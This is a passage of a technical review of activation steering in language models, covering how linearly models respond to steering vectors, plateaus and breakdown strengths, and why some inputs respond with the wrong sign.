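Each attention head weights earlier tokens by a softmax over scores. If a head attends to two tokens with equal scores, and each unit of α raises the first token's score by 1 relative to the second, the first token's weight rises from 0.50 at α = 0 to 0.73 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 2 and 0.95 at α = 3, so each further unit has less effect.

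The MLPs in most current models contain gates, which multiply two functions of the same activation. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write out the first-order response of such an MLP and find that it depends on the values on both sides of the multiplication, which differ between inputs. Take a gate whose two sides are a and b, with a positive so that the gate stays open, and let steering add α to each. The product changes by

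(a + α)(b + α) − ab = α(a + b) + α².

With a = 2, the slope is 3 when b = 1 and −1 when b = −3. In the second case, the effect has the wrong sign until α reaches 1 and the correct sign beyond it. Multiplying two edited quantities is also one reason the combined effect of two edits can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The output softmax adds curvature only when the experimenter measures probabilities. With two possible answers, a small rise in the logit difference changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times that rise. This factor falls from 0.25 at a logit difference of 0 to 0.045 at a difference of 3. Logit differences look more linear than probabilities because they exclude the softmax, but they still include the curvature from normalisation, attention and gates.

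*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) splits the Hessian of a target token's negative log probability into a term from the output softmax and a term from the curvature of the logits. The paper describes the softmax term as usually the larger. This term is zero if the output is a logit difference instead. For the negative log probability, it is large in any direction to which the logits respond strongly, even if they respond linearly, so high curvature of the negative log probability is not evidence that the layers are nonlinear.

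They then steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using only the part of v that lies along the 15 directions of highest curvature. In each of the 36 combinations of model, task and layer, 53% to 100% of results had the wrong sign. Random directions gave 60% to 86% under most conditions, which weakens this as evidence that curvature matters. The measure also counts a result as wrong whenever the target token ends up less likely than its rival, without subtracting the gap that existed before steering. Removing the high-curvature part of v, which is only 1% to 5% of v's squared length, improved the scores of generated text in all 25 comparisons, and this is better evidence that curvature matters.

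### When a constant shift is good enough

One can also ask how well a constant vector replaces the different shifts that individual inputs would need. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives steering vectors from fine-tuned models. A small change to the weights shifts the activation differently on each prompt, and the average shift is the constant vector with the smallest mean squared error. The paper proves that this error is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the dataset and Q is the fastest rate at which the required shift changes with the activation. One vector is therefore accurate if the prompts have similar activations or if the required shift hardly depends on the prompt. Because L covers only the dataset, a small error on similar prompts does not guarantee a small error on distant ones.

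Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, derive the share of the required shifts that the best constant vector reproduces. If the output is equally sensitive to a given shift on every input, that share is

ρ = SNR / (1 + SNR),

where SNR is the squared size of the average shift divided by the average squared deviation from it. When the two are equal, one vector reproduces half. Reproducing 90% requires an SNR of 9.

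In their experiments, one trained vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. This figure is based on average task scores, which ρ does not measure. Constant vectors did worse near the output, where varying the strength from token to token improved the results.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) study when shifting an existing token's activation has the same effect on a single attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. They prove that, with the rest of the context fixed and under a mild condition on the head's weights, some shift matches the added token exactly for a given reading position. The same shift also works exactly for any other position whose query, the vector that the head compares with earlier tokens, differs from the original query only in directions perpendicular to one or two particular directions.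 For all other queries, the error is at most a constant times the distance from the set of queries where the match is exact. Longer prompts can add more of these particular directions, which shrinks the set.

### How token probabilities change with strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out what happens at every strength, in a model simple enough to solve. They make four main assumptions:

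- Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- Every context contains tokens from one concept only.
- The probability of a next token takes one of two values, and the higher one applies when the token and the context share a concept.
- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly. It stores a free vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no attention, MLPs or normalisation.

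The steering vector is the usual difference in means. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability in contexts that express the target concept minus its average in contexts that do not. M is positive for the target concept's tokens and zero or negative for all others. Steering at strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

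The slope of a token z's probability with respect to α is that probability times (M(z) − M̄(α)), where M̄(α) is the average of M over the model's current predictions. As α grows, the predictions shift towards tokens with high M, so M̄(α) rises. A token's probability therefore rises until M̄(α) exceeds M(z), then falls, except that tokens with the highest M always become more likely and those with the lowest M always become less likely.

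For example, suppose the target concept is sadness, and M is 2 for "despair", 1 for "sad", and 0 for the unrelated word "table".

| α | "despair" | "sad" | "table" | Both sadness tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | <0.01 | >0.99 |

The probability of "sad" peaks at α = 2.25 and then falls, although its logit keeps rising relative to that of "table". The peak would be elsewhere in a context with different starting probabilities. The combined probability of the target concept keeps rising as α increases, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that it does so in every context, along a roughly S-shaped curve. They also prove that cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, increases in proportion to α² near α = 0. The increase has no linear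 term because a perfectly trained model already minimizes cross-entropy.

In this model, as in Park and colleagues' theorem about the final embedding, the logits are linear in the steered vector, and the sign claim holds globally for the target concept. The theory explains why the probability of one token can rise and then fall, but not why real models have anti-steerable inputs. Such inputs can exist only if the slope depends on the input, which the assumptions rule out.

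For real transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove results only for the limit of large steering strength. In that limit, normalisation leaves only the direction of the steering vector v, so the logits no longer depend on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models of up to 8 billion parameters and twelve concepts. In middle and late layers, the probability of most plotted tokens rose and then fell as steering strength increased, while that of a few kept rising. Each plot covers a single context and usually shows the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, so the plots favour tokens that are likely at high strength. The tokens that dominated at high strength generally had the most extreme M, as the theory predicts, when the vector was added at the last layer, but not when it was added at intermediate layers. Cross-entropy was U-shaped near zero strength and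 flat at large strengths, as predicted.

The prediction of an S-shaped curve for the whole concept was less accurate. A language model judged whether completions of 12 prompts expressed the concept, and the paper describes the prediction as "more often true than false". Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the curves were less clean for lying than for joy. Some curves dipped before rising again. In one case, steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil first produced words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly accepted. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of this false early rise. The curves average over prompts, so they test only whether the prediction holds on average.

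### Different vectors with the same test results

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behavioural tests cannot establish that a vector is the model's direction for a concept, even if the vector passes all of them. To first order, steering with vector v at strength α changes the logits by αJ(x)v, where the Jacobian J(x) is a matrix with one row of slopes for each token in the vocabulary. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v does not change this first-order effect.

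The proof treats the Jacobian as the same for all inputs. Since it varies, v₀ would have to satisfy the equation for every input at once. The matrix also has far more rows than columns, so there may be no exact solution even for one input. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on many directions having almost no effect. To estimate how many, they measured how activations vary over 200 prompts and found noticeable variation in only about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B. But with one activation per prompt, activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions. Cai and colleagues found that effective steering vectors lie mostly in directions where activations vary little, so low variation does not imply a small effect.

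The main experiment added random vectors at right angles to v and scored the outputs for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, on 100 new prompts. The average score changed by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B, below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible difference. The change would also be this small if neither vector had much effect on the scores. In a separate comparison across different kinds of prompt, some differences reached about 0.7, which the authors attribute to noisy classifiers.

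Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v changed the logits a lot, moving them between 54% and 105% as far as v alone had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further. Geometry accounts for much of this difference. The random replacement is about 1.41 times as far from v as the sum of v and the perpendicular vector is, so if the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, adding the perpendicular vector would move them about 0.71 times as far as the replacement does. In Qwen, this ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. The experiments therefore show that vectors with clearly different effects on the logits can get similar average scores, but not that the vectors are equivalent.

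The paper acknowledges that its proof covers only the linear approximation, that it did not check that the Jacobian ignores the low-variation directions, and that it tested two models at middle layers. It also stresses that the result concerns what a vector represents and does not mean that steering fails.

Cai and colleagues provide stronger evidence that different directions can succeed at the same task. They trained eight sets of vectors one after another for a science benchmark, making each set orthogonal to all earlier sets at every layer. When each set was used alone, the first reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%.

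A simpler argument needs no assumption about the Jacobian's rank. Testing a vector v on one logit difference across 100 prompts measures, to first order, 100 numbers g(xᵢ)·v, where g(xᵢ) is the gradient of the logit difference on prompt xᵢ. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 3,996 independent directions that can be added to v without changing any of these numbers, but adding them can change the result on a new prompt. For example, if the only tested input has gradient (1, 0.5), the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a first-order effect of 5 on it. On an untested input with gradient (−1, 1), their effects are 1 and −5.

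Test results carry over to some untested inputs. If a new input's gradient is a sum of positive multiples of tested gradients, its slope is the same sum of the tested slopes. At small strengths, the vector's effect on the new input therefore has the correct sign if it had the correct sign on every tested input. A new input is likely to come close to this condition if the model's later layers respond to it much as they do to the tested inputs. An input whose gradient points in a direction that no tested prompt covered could have a slope of either sign.

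## Measurements of how linearly models respond to a push

Whether a tested vector will work on a new prompt depends on how much the slope of the model's response differs between real prompts, and on how large the push can get before that slope changes. Researchers have measured both by changing activations and recording the downstream effects. Some found nearly linear responses and others found flat stretches and sudden jumps, largely because they used different kinds and sizes of push.

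### Pushing single neurons

The smallest pushes give the most linear results. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted one MLP neuron at a time and recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual question, such as the name of Japan's capital. They used neurons from all layers of seven models, ranging from BERT to Llama 2 70B. They called a neuron linear on a prompt if the shift and the change in probability had a correlation of at least 0.95 over shifts of up to 2 in either direction. In six of the models, 92% to 97% of randomly chosen neurons met this threshold, compared with 65% in Qwen2.5 7B.

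A correlation of 0.95 still allows a lot of curvature. If shifting a neuron by s changed the output by s + 0.3s², the neuron would just pass the 0.95 threshold, even though the slope of the response would range from −0.2 at s = −2 to 2.2 at s = 2.

Llama 2 7B has 352,256 of these neurons, so shifting one is a tiny push compared with adding a steering vector, which changes many neurons. Zhao and colleagues also shifted groups of neurons by up to 0.5 each and predicted the result by adding up the separate slopes. The predictions got worse as the groups grew, but their correlation with the actual changes was still at least 0.7 for 4,096 neurons. Larger shifts lowered the correlation further.

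### Comparing layers across prompts

Researchers study whole layers by comparing their Jacobians, the matrices of slopes described earlier. Each Jacobian has one row for each number in the layer's output and one column for each number in the layer's input.

Suppose a layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, ab), where the product is the kind of gate described earlier. At (2, 1), the rows of the Jacobian are (1, 1) and (1, 2), so a push of (0.1, 0.1) should change the output by (0.2, 0.3). At (2, −3), the second row is (−3, 2), so the same push should change the output by (0.2, −0.1). An exactly linear layer would have the same Jacobian for every prompt.

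In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, with respect to the last token's activation. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how well their most strongly amplified output directions matched. Jacobians from unrelated prompts scored about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers, where steering generally works best. Jacobians from prompts about a single concept (clouds) scored around 0.5 in the middle layers.

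Another limitation for steering is that the score compares only the directions in which the outputs move, not the inputs that move them. A Jacobian J and its opposite, −J, would get a perfect score of 1, even though every push has opposite effects under the two. A complete reversal is unlikely in a real layer, but even with a high score, the same steering vector could have effects of opposite sign on two prompts.

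Skifstad and colleagues also tracked how errors build up from layer to layer. Their steering method linearises the model once, around an average activation, and then adjusts the push at every layer to keep the activation near a target. They derived an upper limit on the accumulated error by assuming that each layer's error grows with the square of the distance from the reference activation. In ten runs on Gemma 2 2B, the measured error stayed below this limit at every layer. This is weak evidence of linearity, because they set the limit using the largest curvature in sampled runs, and because their method keeps correcting the activation, which a constant steering vector does not do.

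The method's practical results are better evidence that one linearisation can be useful across prompts. With a single set of Jacobians for all prompts, the method reduced the share of toxic continuations in four models from 3%–5% to 0.12%–0.22%. A controller with the same targets but no Jacobians left 0.28%–0.80% toxic. These figures are averages over prompts, so they support only the claim that one linearisation is useful on average.

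### Small linear models of the whole network

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested linear predictions across many layers at once. For each prompt, they held the earlier tokens fixed, computed how each layer responds to small changes in the last token's activation, and compressed the result to 32 dimensions. They then chained these small matrices into a linear surrogate model that predicts how much a push at any layer will change the final score for a concept.

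They compared these predictions with the measured effects of adding and subtracting 0.1 times a unit-length difference-in-means direction, one layer at a time. Over ten classification tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across layers averaged 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large. They also used the surrogate to choose how to divide a push between layers. Pushing equally at every layer often took two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared strengths) as the surrogate's division to produce the same average change.

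The test prompts were new, but they came from the same datasets and used the same templates as the prompts used to build the surrogates. Nettasinghe and Joseph also averaged both the predictions and the measurements over prompts before comparing them. The agreement therefore holds for average effects within a family of related prompts. They call the surrogate "deliberately local".

Nettasinghe and Joseph's measurement also hides one kind of nonlinearity. They subtracted the effect of the negative push from that of the positive push and divided by twice the strength, which cancels the α² term. For the earlier example with effect 2α − α², this calculation gives exactly 2 at every strength and misses the reversal. They found good agreement over a wide range of strengths, from 0.01 to 0.5, but this is little evidence about curvature of that kind. Correlations over layers also ignore scale, so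 a surrogate that overestimated every effect by a factor of two would still score 1.

### Plateaus and sudden jumps

The response to larger pushes can be far from linear. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel noticed that GPT-2's output barely changed as they began moving one prompt's activation towards another's, then changed quickly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with its last word changed to "in". They replaced the first prompt's last-token activation after layer 1 with each of 50 points on the straight line to the second prompt's activation, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved each time.

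For dissimilar prompts like these, the output stayed almost constant near both ends of the line and jumped in between. For similar prompts in Qwen2 0.5B, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions, where the output changes little, separated by narrow boundaries. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Moving the intervention from layer 1 to layer 7 in Qwen2 1.5B smoothed the jump but did not remove it.

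The trend with size can be true alongside Nettasinghe and Joseph's finding that linear surrogates work better in larger models, though the two seem to contradict each other. A push of 0.1 may stay inside one region while a move to another prompt's activation crosses a boundary. A larger model could behave more regularly inside its regions and have sharper boundaries between them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far an activation must move to leave the flat part, or plateau, and whether the distance depends on the direction. They mostly used Gemma 2 9B and pushed the last token's activation at layer 2. They rotated the activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length:

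a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d,

where a is the original activation, θ the angle of rotation and d a unit vector at right angles to a. They recorded how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 short pieces of web text. For each pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the smaller of the two peak responses. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median response exceeds this threshold. It therefore marks a point well up the rise, not the edge of the flat part.

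They then pushed towards mixtures of two directions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the parts of the push along each direction at the point where the plateau breaks, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles at which each direction breaks it alone. The results fitted the curve

(s₁ / sin θ₁)^p + (s₂ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

At p = 2, a push along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as a push along either direction alone. At higher p, the push along the mixture must go further, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The median p was 2.30 for difference-in-means directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, which makes the distance about 5% longer, and 2.02 for random directions, which makes it 0.3% longer. The difference between concept and random directions is small, but it appeared in all six models tested.

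The plateaus may be a result of error correction. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, the concepts interfere with each other, and the model would benefit from filtering out weak mixtures while still responding to pure concept directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could also come from general robustness, or from a mechanism that moves unusual activations back towards the normal range.

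For someone using a steering vector, the plateau matters more than its cause, because a slope measured on the plateau underestimates the effect of a push large enough to leave it. The effect also varies between prompts. At some angles, the gender or wealth direction had a larger effect than a typical random direction on only about 63% of the texts.

### How strong a push can be before output breaks down

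A dose-response curve shows how behaviour changes as steering strength increases. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured such curves for the length of a model's reasoning. They computed a difference-in-means direction from verbose and terse examples, scaled it to unit length, and added it at the last token position in a middle layer throughout generation. They tested about ten prompts at each strength and repeated this five times with fresh samples. They counted a generation as a failure if it did not stop within 2,048 tokens or became repetitive.

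The table compares the range of strengths in which failures were rare with the typical length of the residual stream vector at the steered layer.

| Model | Length of residual stream vector | Range of α with few failures | Range as share of that length | Greatest shortening of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | 15% either way | 15%, at α = −25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 64% down, 85% up | 30%, at α = −6 |
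| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 38% either way | 27%, at α = −4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | 50% either way | 12%, at α = −160 |

The safe values of α differ by a factor of 50 between Mistral and Gemma, mostly because their residual streams differ in size. But even relative to the size of the residual stream, the largest safe push was more than four times as large for Llama as for Qwen.

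Positive and negative steering also failed differently. Positive strengths lengthened the text gradually, from a median of 203 tokens to 258 at α = 40 in Qwen, until generations ran on towards the token limit. Negative strengths shortened the text slightly, then abruptly produced empty answers. A line fitted to the gradual part would have predicted neither failure. The medians exclude failed generations, so a plot of median length can look normal even as more answers fail.

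The curves had much the same shape at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, so the results seem to hold under quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

Steering can damage a model's other abilities even at strengths where few generations fail. Bhandari and Wade gave the models grade-school mathematics problems while steering sentiment at 30% to 50% of the maximum effect. At 16-bit precision, average accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. When they steered length, accuracy fell by an average of 8 points at strengths where under 5% of generations failed, and by 53 points where at least 30% failed.

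Mathematical accuracy can be even more sensitive to a push. According to *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), the largest push that kept Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on a multiplication task within 5 points was 1% of the length of the residual stream vector. In Bhandari and Wade's length experiments, the same model still ended its answers normally at 15%, so normal-looking text is a poor sign that a push is harmless.

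The measured effect of steering also depends on the test. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark did not change at any strength. When they steered every token as a check, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. The model answers these questions in one pass, so last-token steering changes only one activation. In a long written answer, it changes one for every new token.

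### Activations that no prompt produces

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the resulting combination of values ever occurs in real activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces an activation steered with a difference-in-means vector, but they did not determine how close real activations come to steered ones.

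Increasing the strength of a push can move an activation away from real activations and then back towards them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the averages for the seven days lie in order around a loop. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday cuts through the inside of the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the line's midpoint would be 22% of a radius from the centre, far from the average for any day.

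They replaced the model's activation with 50 points along straight lines like this and averaged the output over 16 prompts. The probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated tokens near the midpoint became more likely than any single answer. When the points instead followed a curve through the averages, the probability moved through the days in order. Both paths end at a real average, so on the straight path a half-strength push was less natural than a full-strength one.

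Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far interventions move activations from their natural range. They added mean-difference vectors to activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared the results with the real activations they were meant to reproduce. Averaged over layers, the two sets differed more than sets of real activations naturally differ from each other. They found the same for two other intervention methods. They stress that this divergence need not invalidate a claim about behaviour, because it does no harm if it has no effect on later layers.

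They also built a small network in which the divergence does matter. It has four inputs and three hidden neurons, and labels an activation A if the neurons' outputs sum to more than zero.

- The real examples of A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5.
- The real examples of B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a score of 0.
- The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

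Adding this vector to either example of B changes its label to A, but not always through a pathway that the network uses on real inputs. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the whole positive score comes from a hidden neuron that is inactive on all four real examples. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the score comes from a neuron that is also active on one of the real A examples.

The mean of the two A examples, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a score of 0, so the network does not label it A. Moving the steered activations to the nearest mixture of real A examples gives this same point, so it removes the effect of steering.

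In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can produce a third label, C. The network labels the steered (0, 0, 1, 0) as C once the signal exceeds 0.75, but labels none of the unsteered examples as C until the signal exceeds 1.25. Testing the vector only with weak signals would not reveal this difference. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far they move activations from the natural range.

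### Linear within a prompt, different between prompts

The response can be perfectly linear on every prompt even if the slope differs between prompts. In the earlier example with slopes of 2.5 and −0.5, the response would pass any test of linearity within a single prompt, but the vector's effect would still have the wrong sign on half the inputs. Zhao and colleagues use the phrase "global linear controllability" in their title, but they fitted a separate slope for each neuron, prompt and answer token. They note that the variation between prompts limits the use of these slopes for changing a model's general skills.

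They also found that adding worked examples to the prompts for 22 tasks made the average size of the slopes 5.36 times as large. Part of the increase may come from measuring probabilities rather than logits. If the examples raised the probability of an answer from 0.05 to 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) alone would make the slope about five times as large, even if the logits responded the same way.

Averaging can hide jumps as well as curvature. Suppose steering has no effect on an input until the strength α reaches a threshold, and then raises the logit difference by 1. If four inputs have thresholds of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the average effect at those strengths is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These averages lie exactly on a straight line through zero, although each input responded with a single jump.

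## Steering experiments scored input by input

Testing the sign and size claims requires a separate score for each input. Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse such scores for steering vectors. Later studies looked for properties of a dataset that predict how well its vector will work.

### How much the effect varies within a dataset

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most came from a collection that a language model had written to test for traits such as narcissism or a desire to avoid being shut down. They used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to its logit differences at the seven strengths.

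Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In the dataset on willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, the slopes formed one broad cluster around a high median. Datasets with a low median more often had two clusters with few questions in between, as in the dataset on preferring small immediate rewards. In some of these, one whole cluster was below zero, which explains how almost half the questions in a dataset could be anti-steerable.

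A random direction would produce a share near one half. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of every fitted slope, so such a direction has the wrong sign on half the inputs on average. The share doesn't measure how much harm the vector does, though. Slopes of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same share as slopes of 3 and −3, but in the first case the vector does almost nothing and in the second it has strong, opposite effects. The two-cluster datasets are closer to the second case.

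### Answer letters and yes-or-no wording

Tan and colleagues suspected that some vectors had picked up features of the question format. In many datasets, options (A) and (B) are "Yes" and "No". They grouped the test questions by which letter and which word matched the behaviour. Without bias, the groups would have the same mean steerability, but the means often differed greatly. The vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when the matching answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Vectors generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes", though not in every dataset.

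They also calculated how much of the variance in steerability the letter explained, and how much more the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained. Together, the two explained a large share of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so answer format can't be the only cause of unreliable steering.

Tan and colleagues had already balanced both the letters and the words. To see why balancing was not enough, let D be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Steering should raise D when A is the matching answer and lower it when B is, so a vector that raised D by the same amount on every question would work on half the questions and backfire on the other half. To work on all of them, the vector must favour A on some questions and B on others, which is possible only if the later layers combine it with information about which option has which letter.

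A real vector may have both effects. Suppose each unit of α moves the logit difference D by 1 towards the matching answer and also raises D by 1.5 on every question. The slope is then 2.5 when A matches and −0.5 when B matches. These are the slopes from the earlier worked example, where the interaction between strength and input accounted for 69% of the variance.

Balancing the training questions removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but later layers can still respond to what is left in a way that changes D. Balancing the test questions hides the letter effect, because the effect cancels in the average, which is 1 in this example. Another common remedy is to correct for the model's general preference for one letter. Tan and colleagues point out that this changes how likely the model is to give an answer, but not how much steering changes that likelihood. The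 correction shifts the steered and unsteered scores equally, so the slope stays the same.

### Changing the training prompts

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts produce more reliable vectors. They used 36 datasets from the same collection, again with Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new prompts. Braun's thesis reports the same experiments in more detail.

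They counted an input as anti-steerable if the effect at α = 1 was negative. That effect can have a different sign from a slope fitted over seven strengths. For example, if the effect on an input is −0.5α + 0.8α², the fitted slope is −0.5 but the effect at α = 1 is 0.3.

Each training prompt included at least one of three elements: the answer letter or word, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The possible combinations give seven prompt types. The standard type, which Tan and colleagues also used, includes only the answer.

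| Included in the training prompt | Mean rise in logit difference | Anti-steerable, all 36 datasets | Anti-steerable, six most steerable | Anti-steerable, six least steerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.52 | 33% | 18% | 48% |
| Instruction | 1.20 | 26% | 10% | 43% |
| Examples | 1.34 | 31% | 12% | 50% |
| Answer, instruction | 1.21 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Answer, examples | 0.77 | 41% | 23% | 60% |
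| Instruction, examples | 1.48 | 28% | 10% | 45% |
| All three | 0.68 | 39% | 22% | 55% |

Braun and colleagues summarise the share of anti-steerable inputs across all 36 datasets together as 29% to 43%, slightly higher than the 26% to 41% in their plotted results. They also give a range of 3% to 50% for individual datasets. That range can't hold for every prompt type, because the average over the six least steerable datasets is above 50% for two prompt types.

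All seven types of steering vector raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly best. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between types from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Even so, datasets that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others.

The results for individual inputs agreed much less. Braun found that their correlation between prompt types was mixed, and negative for many pairs that included the examples-only type. Inputs that fail with one vector don't always fail with another, so whether an input is anti-steerable depends partly on which vector the experimenter uses.

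### Agreement and separation

Two properties of the training activations predict which datasets will be hard to steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences that were averaged to produce it. If two training pairs have differences (4, 2) and (2, 4), the steering vector is (3, 3) and the agreement is 0.95. Differences of (9, −3) and (−3, 9) give the same vector but an agreement of 0.45.

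Across the 36 datasets, Braun and colleagues found that agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with mean steerability and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable inputs.

Agreement was modest even in the most steerable datasets. Braun found that the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector in these datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the agreement would be one divided by this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. An agreement of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between a typical difference and the steering vector.

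The other predictor is separability, which measures how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues project all the activations onto the line through the two means and compute the discriminability index,

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. With means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 1, d′ is 2, and if the groups are normally distributed, 16% of each lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The two predictors overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between them.

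Agreement and effect size are related partly because of vector length. When the differences point in many directions, they largely cancel, so their average is short and moves activations less at α = 1. But vector length can't explain the relationship between agreement and anti-steerable inputs, at least for small pushes, because lengthening a vector doesn't change the sign of any input's slope.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors, agreement and a signal-to-noise ratio, on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. Their 38 multiple-choice datasets covered personality, truthfulness and safety. For each model, they correlated each predictor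 with steerability across every combination of dataset and layer. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 for the signal-to-noise ratio and from 0.63 to 0.82 for agreement.

These correlations could arise only because some layers or datasets score high on everything. But the correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed average differences between layers, and it was also 0.74 after they removed average differences between datasets. The ratio generally predicted steerability better than the squared vector length alone, so its success isn't only the automatic effect of length. These results extend the prediction of average effects to newer models. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the slope of the average logit difference, so they didn't test whether the predictors also identify datasets with many anti-steerable inputs.

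### Reading intermediate layers through the output matrix

Billa's predictor works differently, by checking whether the model's own output matrix can already read the concept from an intermediate layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer's activation as if that layer were the last. This gives a linear accessibility profile with three numbers per layer:

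- Linear accuracy is the share of prompts on which the token with the highest logit is the correct next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of".
- The probe gap is the gain in accuracy when a small trained network adjusts the activation before the output matrix reads it.
- Perturbation sensitivity is the amount by which later layers amplify a small random push.

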